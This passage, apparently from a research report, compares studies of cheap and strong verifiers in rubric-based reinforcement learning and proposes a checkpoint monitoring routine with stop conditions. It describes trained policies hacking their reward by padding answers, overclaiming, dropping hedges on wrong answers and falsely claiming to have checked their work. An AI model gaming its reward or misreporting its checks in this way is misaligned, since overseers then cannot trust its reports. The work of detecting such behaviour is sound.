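An Auditor trained only on sycophancy also shortened answers, from 347 tokens to 178 in the transfer experiment, so the method may catch some exploits it wasn't trained on. It requires access to a fixed reward model's internals, which rules out a judge available only through an API. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address faults in the preference data, so it would probably also miss padding that people preferred in the training comparisons.

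### Whether erroneous verifiers matter

Other evidence suggests that cheap verifiers do little harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using 12 verifiers, and had three stronger models grade the results. Models trained with one inexpensive verifier, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point out of 100 below the best in each comparison, and using it cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8%. The researchers picked this verifier after seeing the results, so it may do less well elsewhere.

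Verifiers that agreed more closely with the stronger models didn't always train better policies. On one set of HealthBench questions, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 0.81 against the stronger models and produced a policy that scored 0.37. Grok 4.20 had an F1 of 0.71, but its policy scored 0.46. Very poor verifiers made models worse. For example, training with LFM2 24B lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the harder questions from 0.08 to 0.03.

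Random errors may do little harm and systematic ones a lot, which would reconcile this with the other studies. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance stayed within about a point of error-free training, even with random errors in up to 20% of code-test results. The Rubric Dropout experiments support the second part, since their weak judge erred almost entirely by giving too much credit, and its overclaims grew as the policy learned.

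But this explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. The 12 verifiers were real language models, whose errors are unlikely to be purely random, and most of them still trained useful policies. The study didn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Among its 8-billion-parameter policies, the verifier's false-positive rate explained about 4% of the variation in scores and its false-negative rate about 1%, while the verifier's identity explained 43%. Giving too much credit therefore mattered slightly more than giving too little, but neither rate accounts for most of the difference. Random errors can also do harm. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the verifier that misread features at random did about as much damage as the one that ignored padding.

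The length of training may explain more. Plesner and colleagues stopped at step 99 on HealthBench and step 49 on the other questions. The medical runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lasted much longer, and their HealthBench scores, given here out of 100, show what stopping early would have missed.

| Verifier used in training | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 450 |
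|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21.4 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| Strong | 21.4 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 31.6 |

At step 50, the weak verifier looked as good as the strong one. At step 100 it was about one point out of 100 behind, similar to the gaps in the cheap-verifier study, and by step 450 it was nearly four behind. The comparison between the two studies is reasonable because they used similar learning rates and roughly 120 to 130 questions per step, although their models and other settings differed.

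The studies also used different verifiers and different standards of success. GPT-OSS-120B, which showed no growth in exploitation, was among the 12 verifiers, but GPT-4o-mini wasn't. The cheap-verifier study always graded with the rubric, so it couldn't detect a decline that appeared only when judges graded without one. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial questions to about 4,900 on both, close to the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues say that they can't distinguish useful detail from padding based on their results and that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

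The evidence supports using a cheap verifier for short runs with outside checks, but it doesn't show that such a verifier remains safe over hundreds of steps. A direct test would run two verifiers with equal error rates, one making random errors and the other systematic errors, for at least 400 steps and judge the results with and without the rubric.

### A monitoring routine

A training run can use a cheap verifier to score answers and an expensive one to monitor them. At the prices in the cheap-verifier study, scoring the 96,000 answers in a 100-step run would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. Using Opus only to check 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints would cost about $800.

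Before the run, test the verifier on matched pairs, set aside about 300 questions and save the starting model's answers to them. Then:

1. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the policy answer the same questions with the same settings.
2. Record the median length, the share of answers cut off, and the shares containing hedges, strengtheners, self-praise or claims of having checked. Report the wording separately for right and wrong answers where their correctness is known.
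3. Score the answers with the training verifier and the reference judge, and calculate the overclaim fraction.
4. Count total and wrong claims in a random sample of about 30 answers.
5. Every 100 steps, have the reference judge compare the policy's answers with the starting model's without the rubric, in both orders. Repeat the comparison with answers of similar length.
6. Read some of the highest-scoring answers. If a new phrase or structure keeps appearing, count it in earlier checkpoints.

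A single bad reading shouldn't stop a run. With 300 questions, a judge with no preference would favour one side by up to about six percentage points by chance, and frequent checking makes a false alarm more likely. The limits below are suggestions to adjust for the task.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Answers grow while the reference judge's score also rises | Continue, and apply the deletion test to a sample |
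| The overclaim fraction rises at three checkpoints in a row | Pause and read the disputed criteria |
| The reference judge's score stays clearly below its peak for three checkpoints while the training score rises | Stop |
| Without the rubric, the judge prefers the starting model on more than 56% of questions, and a repeat on new questions agrees | Stop |
| Claims of having checked become more common, but the tool logs show no more checks | Stop |
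| Wrong answers lose their hedges or gain strengtheners at three checkpoints in a row | Stop |
| Answers collapse to a few words, or most reach the length limit | Stop |

After stopping, the developer should return to the checkpoint with the best reference score among those that pass the comparison without the rubric. Before resuming, the developer should use the deletion test for padding, or the neutral rewrite for confident wording, to find out what the verifier was rewarding, and correct it. The reference judge shouldn't be part of the new reward, because the policy could learn to exploit it too, and the developer would then need another judge for monitoring.
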